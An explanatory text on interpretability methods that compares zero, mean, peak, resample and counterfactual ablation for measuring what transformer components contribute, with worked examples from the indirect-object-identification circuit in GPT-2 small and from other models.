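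Percentages can exaggerate how much a circuit's error varies across prompts. Wu and colleagues found a prompt on which a circuit's error was about 20 times the effect it was supposed to reproduce, although the relative error was low on most similar prompts. Such extremes typically arose because the full model's effect on the prompt was close to zero, so dividing by it turned a modest error into a large percentage. Reporting raw logit differences beside the percentages would show where this happened.

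Even a signed logit difference doesn't show whether the right answer's logit fell or a wrong answer's rose. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested two-step questions, such as one that requires identifying the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba, to reach the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the intermediate answer's by 4.1. Zeroing a separately chosen group of neurons lowered the right answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the intermediate answer's by 2.7. Both interventions shifted the logit difference by roughly 8, but copying activations raised the intermediate answer's logit more.

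A gain for the expected wrong answer is stronger evidence when rival explanations predict different wrong answers. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) transplanted an internal state from a donor prompt into the model's processing of another prompt. The transplant might carry the donor's finished answer or one piece of information that the model combines with data from the receiving prompt. With standard donors, both explanations predict the same output, which the model gave in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run. With donors for which the predictions differ, the model gave the combined answer in 1,969 of 1,994 cases and the donor's answer in 12.

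*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) also chose its prompts so that a successful transplant would produce a specific wrong symbol that appears nowhere in the donor's prompt. It then compared that symbol with other wrong candidates. If the transplanted component only damaged the output, there would be no reason for that symbol to gain more than the others.

For multiple-choice questions, an ablation might shift a model's output toward an option because of its letter rather than its meaning. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) checked for this in models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, by replacing the option letters with numbers and, separately, rewording the prompt. The effect of each of the four ablations tested kept its original direction.

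In the running example, the names to track include those in the source prompt. If head 9.9 brings in "Alice" from the ABC prompt, the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" measures only the support that "John" lost. The probability of "Alice" shows whether the replacement also supplied a false answer.

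## Zero and mean ablation: writing in a fixed value

The simplest replacement values are the same for every prompt. *Zero ablation* replaces a component's activation with zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average activation over a chosen set of prompts, the *reference set*:

zero ablation: M_A(x, 0)

mean ablation: M_A(x, μ), where μ = E[A(X)]

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compare the two by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt:

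A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). On IOI prompts, a head that copies names might always write something that raises the logits of names in general, which would be part of μ. The name whose logit it raises most changes from prompt to prompt, so that information is in δ(x).

### Zero ablation

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the zeroing of attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed each of BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little. Testing every head this way takes one evaluation per head. An experimenter can apply zero ablation to any task without preparing a reference set or a second prompt.

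Li and Janson write zeros at every token position except the first, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. Heads may attend to that position when no other token gives them a strong signal. Its activation can't differ between prompts, so overwriting it would delete no information about the input but could disturb the heads that attend to it.

Zero ablation tests how much the model depends on everything a component writes. If setting head 9.9's output to zero changes the answer, the model may have needed the name or a fixed offset that the head adds on every prompt. This result alone doesn't show which. Park and colleagues therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

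### Where to write the zeros

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into one list of 768, multiplies the list by the output projection matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each number in the result mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so head 0 has to be ablated before the projection, by zeroing the first 64 numbers in the list. Zeroing the first 64 numbers after the projection removes part of every head's output rather than all of head 0's. The code runs without an error in either case because the result also has 768 numbers.

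*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports finding this mistake in existing code and measures its consequences on a copying task, in which the prompt gives four words, repeats the first three and stops where the fourth should come. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects from the faulty method and the correct one had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. The same problem applies to mean ablation, because writing an average into the wrong slice would be just as meaningless.

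Even in the right place, zeroing a head's 64 numbers doesn't remove the fixed bias vector that GPT-2's attention layers add after the projection.

### How removing one output rescales the others

A transformer normalises the residual stream before each attention layer, each MLP block and the final output. In Li and Janson's simplified description, it divides the vector by its length. (GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the vector's 768 numbers first and multiplies by learned weights afterwards.) The strength of each component's contribution therefore depends on the length of the whole sum, so changing one component's output rescales all the others.

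Suppose a head writes the same vector, of length 6, on every prompt, and this vector is at right angles to the sum of everything else in the stream, which has length 8. The total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10. Zeroing the head leaves a length of 8, so after normalisation everything else is 10/8 = 1.25 times as large as before. If the head's vector favours neither name and the other components give "John" a lead of 3.56, zeroing the head raises that lead to 4.45. An experimenter could conclude that the head had been suppressing the right answer, although it carries no information about names. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the head's average is the vector it always writes.

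For a head whose output varies, mean ablation also shortens the stream, only by less. The average squared length of an activation is

E‖A(X)‖² = ‖μ‖² + E‖δ(X)‖²

so μ is shorter than a typical activation whenever the output varies at all. A head that writes vectors of length 6 in many different directions can have an average close to zero, in which case the two methods nearly coincide.

Zeros can disturb attention in a similar way. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of the weight matrices in five models of about a billion parameters and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They note that zeroing query and key weights can change the scale of the attention scores, and therefore how evenly a head spreads its attention. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the softmax gives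 them attention weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Halving the scores gives 0.88 and 0.12.

Roll and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they set the weights to their averages instead of zero. Trained weights usually average close to zero, so the two replacements were probably almost the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about activations.

### When zero is a neutral value

Zero ablation measures deletion well if dropout has trained the later layers to treat zero as missing information. The usual form of dropout isn't enough for whole heads, because it zeroes individual numbers independently. At a rate of 10%, the probability that all 64 numbers in a head's output are zero together is 10⁻⁶⁴, so this almost never happens in training. The developers would have to drop entire heads and MLP blocks instead. The later layers would then regularly have to work without a given head,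 and would learn to predict as well as the remaining components allow.

Such training also reduces the quantity the experimenter wants to measure, because the training loss now includes the loss with random components zeroed. If head 9.9 is missing in a tenth of the forward passes during training, a second head that copies the same name lowers the loss. Zeroing either head then changes little, even if the model fails when both are zeroed. Li and Janson conclude that the measurements become more accurate but possibly less useful.

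### What mean ablation keeps

Wang and colleagues switched to mean ablation after zero ablation gave noisy results on IOI, perhaps because zero ablation removed fixed offsets. A small calculation shows another source of noise and what each method can detect.

Suppose a later step reads the component along a direction w, so that the component adds w·A(x) to some score. Ablation then changes the score by

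zero: −w·μ − w·δ(x)

mean: −w·δ(x)

The deviations δ(x) average to zero over the reference set. If the prompts in the experiment come from the same distribution and w is the same for all of them, mean ablation removes only the variation between prompts and does not change the average score. Zero ablation shifts the average by −w·μ. A head that raises the score for "a name comes next" by the same amount on every prompt can therefore have a large effect under zero ablation and none under mean ablation.

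The lead of the right name behaves differently because its direction depends on the prompt. It points from "Mary" to "John" when John is the receiver and the opposite way when Mary is. Mean ablation lowers the average lead by the average of w(x)·δ(x), which is large if the head's output follows the right answer from prompt to prompt, as head 9.9's does. Zero ablation adds w(x)·μ to the drop on each prompt. If the names swap roles at random, this extra term is positive on some prompts and equally negative on others, so it averages to zero. Ignoring normalisation, the two methods should therefore lower the average lead on IOI by the same amount for a head that acts directly on the logits. Zero ablation only adds variation between prompts, which may be some of the noise that Wang and colleagues saw. On a task where the right answer is always "true", the extra term wouldn't cancel.

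### Whether position is part of the task

Using a case with a known solution, Miller and colleagues show that the choice between keeping and deleting constant information can determine what belongs in a circuit. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. Their X-Proportion model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has two layers with one attention head each, and the second-layer head computes the proportion.

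One connection runs from the input embedding straight to that head. The model uses it only for the position of each character, which the head needs to pick out the earlier ones. Position codes are the same in every prompt, so writing in the embedding from another prompt leaves them unchanged, and the model works as before. By this test, the connection isn't part of the circuit. Writing in zeros destroys the codes, so the connection counts as essential under zero ablation.

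The paper that introduced ACDC counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, in line with zero ablation. But the three search methods it compared replaced activations with ones from other prompts, or approximated the effect of doing so, and all three appeared to miss part of that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections and scored all three against the circuit that is correct under this kind of replacement. Each recovered it perfectly, both on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model that reverses its input.

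Mean ablation keeps the position codes if it uses a separate average for each position, but it erases the differences between them if it uses one average pooled over all positions.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model outputs. The advice on mean ablation is sound, but the advice on zero ablation is more doubtful, because zeros also remove offsets that have nothing to do with names and rescale the rest of the stream. A researcher who wants to delete the information that a name comes next could instead average over prompts in which other kinds of words come next. That information then varies within the reference set, so mean ablation removes most of it without these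 side effects.

### Choosing the prompts to average over

So what counts as constant depends on the reference set. The table shows what information would remain if we replaced a head's output at the last token of an IOI prompt with each of several averages.

| Reference set | What the average still conveys |
|---|---|
| IOI prompts from the same template | the sentence structure, that a name comes next, and that a name repeats |
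| ABC prompts from the same template | the sentence structure, and that a name comes next |
| ABC prompts from all templates | that a name comes next |
| Ordinary text | only what is typical of text in general |

Wang and colleagues chose the second row, averaging within each template. The word at a given position can be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and they wanted to preserve this grammatical information. Because their replacement value depends on the prompt's template, the method is a partial ablation under Li and Janson's definition, whereas replacing with a constant average over all templates would be a total ablation.

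The size of the reference set matters too. An average over n independent prompts retains some information particular to those prompts, and its typical deviation from the true mean is 1/√n times that of a single activation. Wang and colleagues used around seven prompts per template, which leaves about 38% of the typical deviation. For a head that copies names, such an average still contains weak traces of seven particular names. Miller and colleagues varied the number of ABC prompts in the average and found that the IOI circuit reproduced the full model steadily better as the number increased. Part of the circuit's measured quality therefore came from how thoroughly averaging had removed information about individual names.

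#### Averages by token position

Most experimenters compute a separate average for each token position, since activations near the start of a sentence differ from those at its end. Li and Janson did this over 20,000 prompts and ran into a problem with IOI, whose templates vary in length. If one prompt in the reference set has 20 tokens and no other has more than 19, the average at position 20 is just that prompt's own activation.

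Writing this value into a run on the longest prompt deletes nothing. This is especially serious because it happens at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Ablating head 9.9 there would have no effect on that prompt, however much the model depends on the head. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree at positions that only a few prompts reach.

Li and Janson solve this with m, the length of the shortest prompt. They keep a separate average for each position before m and pool the activations from position m onwards into a single average, which they write in at all of those positions. This prevents any single prompt from dominating the result. But the pooled average mixes activations at the final "to" of short prompts with activations at nouns and verbs in the middle of long ones, so it carries less information about the word at a given position than an average over matching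 positions would.

#### Tasks without a natural reference set

Prompts rarely line up unless people wrote them from templates. Park and colleagues used zeros for this reason when they studied attention heads that appear in models after training for mathematical reasoning. Their prompts differed in length, content and stage of reasoning, so they saw no faithful way to choose a reference set. They also tried mean ablation in a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ablating five "reasoning" heads lowered its score on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five heads from the base model's circuit. They took the similar drops as another reason to prefer zeros.

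The second reason is weaker than the first, because similar drops would be correct if the two groups matter about equally once their fixed offsets stay in place. In the main experiments on the same model and benchmark, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the base-model heads lowered it to 53.0. Some of that gap could come from offsets that have little to do with reasoning. Zeroing a third group, taken from a circuit for trivia questions, brought the scores on all four benchmarks to zero, which looks more like general damage than the loss of a mathematical skill. But in the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the trivia heads lowered two of the four scores by less than 3 points each and raised the other two.

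### Why the mean suits linear computation

An experimenter who has to replace a varying activation with one value might reasonably choose the value with the smallest average error. If the error is the squared distance from the true activation, that value is the mean. Li and Janson point out that the mean remains the best choice when the error is in the model's output, provided that the later computation is linear in the component. The output then has the form

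M_A(x, a) = B(x)a + c(x)

where the matrix B(x) and the vector c(x) may depend on the rest of the prompt. The average squared distance between the ablated and original outputs is

E‖B(X)a − B(X)A(X)‖² = E‖B(X)(a − μ) − B(X)δ(X)‖²

Expanding the square produces a cross term that contains both a − μ and δ(X). If B(X) is independent of A(X), this term averages to zero, because δ(X) does. What remains is

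E‖B(X)(a − μ)‖² + E‖B(X)δ(X)‖²

The second part doesn't depend on a. The first can't be negative and is zero when a = μ, so no other constant does better.

The independence condition is easy to violate. Suppose a component outputs 0 or 1 equally often, and the later layers multiply its output by 3 when it is 0 and by 1 when it is 1. Replacing the output with a constant a gives an average squared error of ½[9a² + (a − 1)²]. This is 1.25 for the mean, a = 0.5, but 0.45 for a = 0.1. In a transformer, attention weights and normalisation act as such multipliers, and they depend on the same prompt that determines the component's output.

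The best constant also depends on how error is measured. In the softened two-input classifier, if the logit difference is proportional to A and x is three times as common as x′, the average logit difference is 2.3, which gives the first label a probability of 0.91. The constant prediction with the lowest average KL divergence from the original predictions is their average, which gives that label a probability of 0.745. The average divergence is 0.63 nats under mean ablation and 0.51 nats under the best constant prediction. The mean is a reasonable choice here, but it makes the classifier somewhat too confident.

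#### A component that later layers read through its absolute value

Nonlinear computation can make the mean much worse. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half the prompts and +1 on the other half, and later layers use only its absolute value. (An MLP block can compute this with two neurons, one of which passes on positive values while the other passes on negative values with the sign reversed.) Let the resulting logit difference in favour of the right answer be

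4.6 × (2|A| − 1)

On every prompt, |A| is 1 and the difference is 4.6, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. The mean of −1 and +1 is 0, and writing in 0 changes the difference to −4.6, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99. The loss is 4.50 nats on every prompt. Doubling the weight from 4.6 to 9.2 roughly doubles the loss, which has no upper limit as the weight grows.

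Yet only this component's sign varies, and the sign is irrelevant to the answer. Writing in +1 on every prompt deletes the sign completely without increasing the loss, so by Li and Janson's definition the whole 4.50 nats is spoofing. Zero ablation fails in the same way because the component's mean is zero.

The example also qualifies the claim that mean ablation preserves constant information, because |A| = 1 on every prompt in the task but not after averaging. If a linear function of the activation is constant across the task, such as one coordinate or the score along one direction, the mean activation gives the same value. Constant information that later layers extract with a nonlinear function may be lost. For example, a head might always write a vector of the same length but in a different direction for each name. The average of these vectors can be much shorter, so a later layer that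 responds to length would receive a signal it never gets from that head on a real prompt.

### Peak ablation

Another option is to write in the most common value, which in the example above would be −1 or +1, and neither does any harm. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose this method, called *peak ablation*, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They apply it to single numbers in the output of attention heads, before the output projection. They sort each number's values over a dataset into narrow bins, find the fullest bin and write in its midpoint.

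The idea rests on a simple model in which a neuron stays at a default value when the input contains nothing relevant, and moves away from that value in proportion to the features it detects. Most of the neurons that Pochinkov and colleagues plotted had activation distributions with a single peak around zero, but a minority peaked elsewhere, and some had two peaks, neither at zero. On their account, ablation does harm by removing what the neuron had computed and by adding noise, which grows with the distance between the replacement and the default. This resembles the division into deletion and spoofing, but it treats spoofing only as noise, so it doesn't account for a replacement that is clear evidence for a wrong answer.

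Pochinkov and colleagues tested the methods by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%. With half the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. The methods ranked in the same order on OPT 1.3B's loss. In a vision transformer, they didn't differ significantly. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, peak values did slightly better than the others at first, but with 90% of neurons ablated they did worse, at 6.4% accuracy against 10.5% for means and 11.2% for zeros. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the best replacement value depends on the model. Small gaps between the methods would be expected when most neurons' mean and peak values are both close to zero.

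Choosing each neuron's peak separately can also produce a combination that never occurs. If three neurons take the values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally often, each neuron is most often 0, so peak ablation writes in (0, 0, 0). Mean ablation writes in (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which never occurs either.

Peak ablation is even riskier for components that carry the answer. Suppose x makes up 51% of the inputs to the softened two-input classifier. The most common value of A is then A(x). Writing in A(x) leaves the answer on x unchanged but makes the classifier confidently wrong on x′, so the average loss is 0.49 × 4.50, or about 2.2 nats. The mean lies near the midpoint of A(x) and A(x′), and writing it in gives an average loss of about 0.64 nats if the logit difference is proportional to A. The peak is a sensible choice when a component has a default value that indicates nothing in particular,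 but when each of the component's common values stands for an answer, the peak is evidence for one of those answers.

### When the two methods agree, and when they don't

Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes little difference. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small by their effect on recalling facts, over 500 pairs of prompts. The first MLP block ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the activation from the paired prompt. But this is an easy test, because a component as important as the first MLP block is likely to stand out under any method. Wang and colleagues had already found that removing any single MLP block except the first did little harm to GPT-2 small's performance on IOI.

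A 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, had a very different outcome. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature was active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time, and the experimenter looked for the head that activated it. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a token A followed by a token B, and ended in a second A.

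Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 (L12H3) cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the next largest reported drop was 19%. Replacing L12H3's output with its average over the same test sequences raised the activation by 7%, and mean-ablating any head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%. The clear link between L12H3 and the feature that appeared under zero ablation was absent under mean ablation.

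The experimenter attributes the drop to the model reacting unpredictably to zero, a value the head never produced in training. This is plausible because Gemma 2 normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, so zeroing one head rescales the contributions of the others. If this explains the drop, L12H3 has no special role in detecting repetition.

But L12H3 could also drive the feature by about the same amount on every test sequence. All of the sequences contained a repeated token, so the head's average would include a signal meaning "this token has occurred before", and mean ablation would leave that signal in place. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over ABC prompts. The earlier calculation makes a near-constant effect hard to dismiss. If the average comes from the position where the feature is measured, and the feature responds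 linearly to the head, mean ablation can't change the feature's average activation, however strongly the head drives it. The 7% rise would have to come from nonlinear steps between the head and the feature.

One result from the same experiment counts somewhat against this reading. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods, so mean ablation could detect at least some effects on these sequences. But that feature may have varied more from one sequence to the next, which would have left more variation for mean ablation to remove.

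The feature may also depend on several heads. The experimenter thought it slightly more likely that many heads each contribute a little than that a few can replace one another. No later head can have compensated for L12H3, because the heads in a layer run in parallel and the feature was measured right after layer 12. Only that layer's MLP block runs between the heads and the measurement. Earlier layers could still have written the same signal to the residual stream.

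These effect sizes come from a single training run of the autoencoder, although the experimenter reports that the qualitative finding held in three runs. A different reference set would help decide between the explanations. If L12H3 signals repetition, replacing its output with its average over matching sequences without a repeated token should lower the feature's activation. If the activation doesn't change, the zeros probably caused the 57% drop.

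## Resample and counterfactual ablation: writing in a value from another input

A component may never produce zero, or its own average, on any real prompt. An experimenter can avoid such values by running the model on a second prompt and copying the component's activation from that run into the original one. The copied value does occur on a real prompt, although it may never occur together with the other activations in the original run.

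What the experiment tests depends on how the experimenter picks the second prompt. *Resample ablation* draws it at random, without regard to x. *Counterfactual ablation* builds it from x by changing the words that decide the answer:

resample ablation: M_A(x, A(X′)), with X′ drawn independently of x

counterfactual ablation: M_A(x, A(π(x))), where π is the rule that turns x into its partner

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Heimersheim and Nanda give "resample ablation" as another name for copying from a paired prompt, whereas Li and Janson reserve it for independent draws. In a given paper, "resample ablation" may therefore refer to either method.

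### The two procedures

For resample ablation, the experimenter does the following:

1. Draw a prompt x′ at random from the task distribution.
2. Cut or pad x′ so that it has as many tokens as x.
3. Run the model on x′ and save the component's output at every position.
4. Run the model on x, write each saved output in at the same position, and record the loss.
5. Repeat with fresh draws and other prompts, and average the losses.

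For counterfactual ablation, the preparation is different:

1. Choose a rule π that changes the deciding words and keeps everything else.
2. Apply it to x. If each new word has as many tokens as the old one, the two prompts line up without cutting or padding.
3. Save the component's outputs on π(x), write them into the run on x, and average the losses over prompts.

The rule can include chance. The ABC rule for IOI, for example, picks its three unrelated names at random.

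If x′ is longer than x, Li and Janson cut it to the length of x by keeping only its opening tokens. If x′ is shorter, they add padding tokens at its start, which lines up the last tokens of the two prompts. Cutting doesn't line them up, so the final "to" of x may receive an activation from the middle of x′, where a head like 9.9 has no receiver's name to copy yet. The same head can therefore bring in a false name on some draws and little on others.

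*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, also truncates the source and copies position by position over the length the two texts share. Each pair consists of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. The two answers can have unrelated words at the same position, so this procedure matches the texts by topic but hardly by position.

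### Why unrelated prompts spoof in both ways

Li and Janson illustrate the problem with two IOI prompts from different templates. In the first, Alice and Bob find a bone at the store, and the prompt stops just before naming the person Alice gave it to. The second ends "Charlie and David had a long argument, and Charlie said to". If a name-copying head's final output on the first prompt is replaced with its final output on the second, the head supplies evidence for "David", the second prompt's answer.

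The replacement also conflicts with the rest of the run. An activation usually contains information about the token at its position and the tokens around it. If the prompts are lined up by position, the experimenter may write a head's output at "David" into the position of "bone", where the embedding and all the other heads still encode "bone", a mixture that no training text produced.

A partner that shares nearly all its tokens with x avoids most of these conflicts. Its activations at "store" or "gave" were computed from almost the same words, so they fit the rest of the run. Li and Janson consider this the main reason counterfactual ablation is popular. Such a partner doesn't prevent the other form of spoofing, because it can still have its own answer.

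They cite a difference between two tasks as evidence. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes prompts like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", and any later year is right. All the prompts come from one template, so two random draws differ only in the noun and the years. Resample ablation caused a relatively low loss on this task and a relatively high one on IOI, whose templates differ in structure. The comparison is suggestive, but the tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of right answers.

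IOI allows a more direct comparison. The ablation loss gap, averaged over the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, was 0.056 nats with random draws and 0.030 nats with counterfactuals. The two methods ranked the components similarly (rank correlation 0.83). The gap is probably smaller with counterfactuals partly because they introduce fewer contradictions, but they also delete less information.

#### An older form of the problem

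Researchers faced the same choice when they began measuring how much a model relies on each input feature. Suppose a model predicts a person's health from height and weight, and we want to remove weight. *Marginal* removal draws a replacement weight from the whole population, which can produce a person two metres tall who weighs 40 kilograms. The model's response to such a person may be a poor guide to how it normally uses weight.

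*Conditional* removal draws the replacement weight from people of the same height. This keeps the combinations of height and weight realistic, but the replacement retains the information that height gives about weight. Conditional distributions are also hard to sample from. Li and Janson describe approximations from image research, such as resampling a pixel given only a small patch around it, or filling it in with a generative model.

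Resample ablation applies marginal removal to components. Conditional removal would have almost no effect on a component, because the other activations nearly determine its value A(x), so a replacement drawn to agree with all of them would be almost exactly A(x). Counterfactual ablation is a compromise in which the replacement must agree with chosen features of the prompt, such as its template, but not with every other activation.

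### How a paired value leaks information about x

This agreement makes counterfactual ablation only partial, because the replacement depends on x and can contain information about x that helps with the task.

Li and Janson give an IOI example in which "Alice and Bob … Alice gave" becomes "Charlie and David … Charlie gave". All the names differ, but the person named first still does the giving. When Wang and colleagues used this type of source prompt on the S-Inhibition heads, the correct name's lead fell only to 2.45, because the position signal was still correct. According to their fitted sum, losing both the name and position signals would have removed nearly the whole lead. Treating the smaller drop as the effect of removing these heads' information would therefore greatly underestimate their contribution. ABC prompts avoid this problem because no name in them repeats.

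Swapping the values of two inputs leaks even more information about the current input. In the softened two-input classifier, suppose the experimenter always writes A(x′) into the run on x and A(x) into the run on x′. The replacement always comes from the other input, so a reader who knew about the swap could identify the current input and recover the right answer every time. The classifier's weights don't account for the swap, so it gives the wrong answer and loses 4.50 nats. All of this loss comes from spoofing, because the replacement deletes no information about the input.

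### Choosing the counterfactual

The rule π also determines what the experiment can detect. The table applies Heimersheim and Nanda's IOI variants to "When Mary and John …, Mary gave …", where the receiver is the second person named.

| Source prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What the test can find |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | the receiver's name and position | components that carry either |
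| John and Mary …, John gave | the receiver's name but not its position | components that carry the name |
| Alice and Bob …, Alice gave | the names but not the pattern | where the model represents names |
| Mary and John …, Alice gave | whether a name repeats | components that respond to repetition |
| Alice and Bob …, Carol gave | all names, and whether one repeats | components relevant to any of these |

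They make the same point with factual recall. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", using a source prompt about the Louvre helps find the components that track the landmark, and using an Italian translation helps find those that track the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" does the same for the attribute the model looks up. When exploring, they suggest using prompts that differ only slightly, to narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they suggest prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use.

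An experimenter can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, which doesn't require a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if there is slightly too little noise, the model may still recover the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the key tokens with similar ones instead. They found tentative signs that some corruptions put the model in unfamiliar states and make the results unreliable.

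#### Swapped names and absent names

Two reasonable IOI counterfactuals can give the same head different scores. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit of the name it copies, the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 3.56, and later components don't respond to the change. If the source is the prompt in which John gives, the replacement takes 1.5 from "John" and adds 1.5 to "Mary", so the difference falls to 0.56. If the source is an ABC prompt, "John" still loses 1.5, but the head adds 1.5 to "Alice" or "Bob" instead of "Mary", so the difference falls only to 2.06.

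The measured effect is twice as large with the swapped names, although the head and its normal contribution are the same. Half of the larger effect comes from added evidence for "Mary". With the ABC source, the false evidence is for names that aren't part of the logit difference, so the measured effect is closer to that of deletion alone.

#### A starting year that permits almost every answer

For the greater-than task, Li and Janson's counterfactual changes the last two digits of the first year to 01. "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" becomes "The conflict began in 1801 and ended in 18". The century and the noun stay the same, and every ending from 02 to 99 becomes valid.

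Suppose an idealised model spreads its probability evenly over all later years of the century. It uses ten endings for 1889 (90 to 99) and 98 for 1801 (02 to 99). Treating 1889 as 1801 raises the loss by log(98/10), or about 2.28 nats, because much of the probability moves to years that are too early. Treating 1850 as 1801 raises it by only log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Because 1801 is earlier than both years, the replacement never rules out a valid ending. Writing 1889 into a run on 1850 would make the model assign zero probability to every year from 1851 to 1889, all of which are valid.

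But writing in 01 still supplies evidence for an early start rather than just removing information about the first year. A model with no information about that year should favour late endings, because 99 is valid for nearly every start and 03 for hardly any. If every starting year from 01 to 98 is equally common, this hedged prediction has an average loss of about 0.6 nats, compared with about 1.0 for the 01 counterfactual. The extra loss comes from spoofing, even though the counterfactual looks neutral.

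#### Tasks that resist pairing

Some research questions have no obvious partner prompt. To study the word "not", a researcher might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra token shifts everything after it, so "city" lines up with "a", and "in" with "city". Li and Janson also give the examples of instructions in which the order of the steps matters and misspelled words that split into a different number of tokens.

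They also expect future questions to be broader, such as whether a component is involved in mathematics or in grammar generally. Ordinary text on such topics doesn't come in aligned pairs, and each new pairing rule takes human judgement. For a narrow task with a good template, though, they consider counterfactual ablation perhaps the best earlier way to measure deletion.

### Carrying an answer and being needed for it

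Spoofing is a problem when the experimenter wants to measure the effect of missing information, but other experiments are designed to produce it. If copying one activation from x′ into a run on another input makes the model give the answer to x′, the activation contained something that can determine the answer in that run.

*PatchLens* copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". It treats a shift towards "Paris" as evidence that the activation was causally sufficient for that answer in the new context. The shift doesn't show that the model needs the component, because other components may also be sufficient for the answer. The guide goes too far when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. The activation may hold part of the information and have no effect until a second component changes as well.

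Heimersheim and Nanda separate the two questions by the direction in which activations are copied. *Noising* copies a counterfactual activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the answer. *Denoising* copies a clean activation into a counterfactual run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. They illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third.

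| How the third component combines A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both (AND) | breaks the answer | has no effect |
| It needs either one (OR) | has no effect | restores the answer |

If a behavior requires both component A and component B (an AND arrangement), A is necessary but not sufficient. If either component is enough (an OR arrangement), A is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who copies values between inputs in only one direction can miss both components.

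Denoising a late component can restore the output without showing where the computation took place. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron restores "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone does not restore "Prize" if the word "Peace" is still missing.

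With an answer-swapping pair, the same run counts as noising if x is the clean input and as denoising if x′ is. The result can therefore be evidence about both necessity and sufficiency, but a logit difference that crosses zero doesn't show how much of the change came from removing x's information and how much from supplying information from x′. An ABC source has no definite answer to transfer, so it can only test necessity.

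### A theorem on copying and deleting

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* gives this distinction an exact form. It considers an idealised model that decides between two answers by the sign of a score. The score is a sum:

s(x) = s₀(x) + c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + c_k(x)

Here cᵢ(x) is the contribution of component i on input x, and s₀(x) is everything else. No component responds to a change in another. The theorem compares two interventions in a run on x:

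copying component i from x′ changes the score by cᵢ(x′) − cᵢ(x)

deleting component i changes the score by −cᵢ(x)

The effect of copying in a value from another input depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while the effect of deleting depends on the component's level on the input under study, so either effect can be larger. The paper deletes by editing weights, but it proves that, for a single component, removing a direction from the activation has the same effect as removing it from the output weights.

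The redundancy example needs only two components. Each contributes −½ on x and 1 on x′, and nothing else contributes to the score. The score is therefore −1 on x and 2 on x′, so the model gives different answers. The table shows the effect of replacing one component's contribution in the run on x. The row for the average isn't in the paper but follows from the same sum.

| Replacement for one component | Score on x | Answer |
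|---|---|---|
| Its own value, −½ | −1 | that of x |
| Zero | −½ | that of x |
| The average over the pair, ¼ | −¼ | that of x |
| Its value on x′, 1 | ½ | that of x′ |

Each component carries enough evidence to decide the answer, and the model does not need both. In this additive model, replacing a component's output with its average over the pair of inputs moves the score half as far as copying in its output from the other input. An experimenter who judges importance by whether the answer flips could therefore find the component important when copying and dispensable when averaging, even though no later component adjusted to the ablation.

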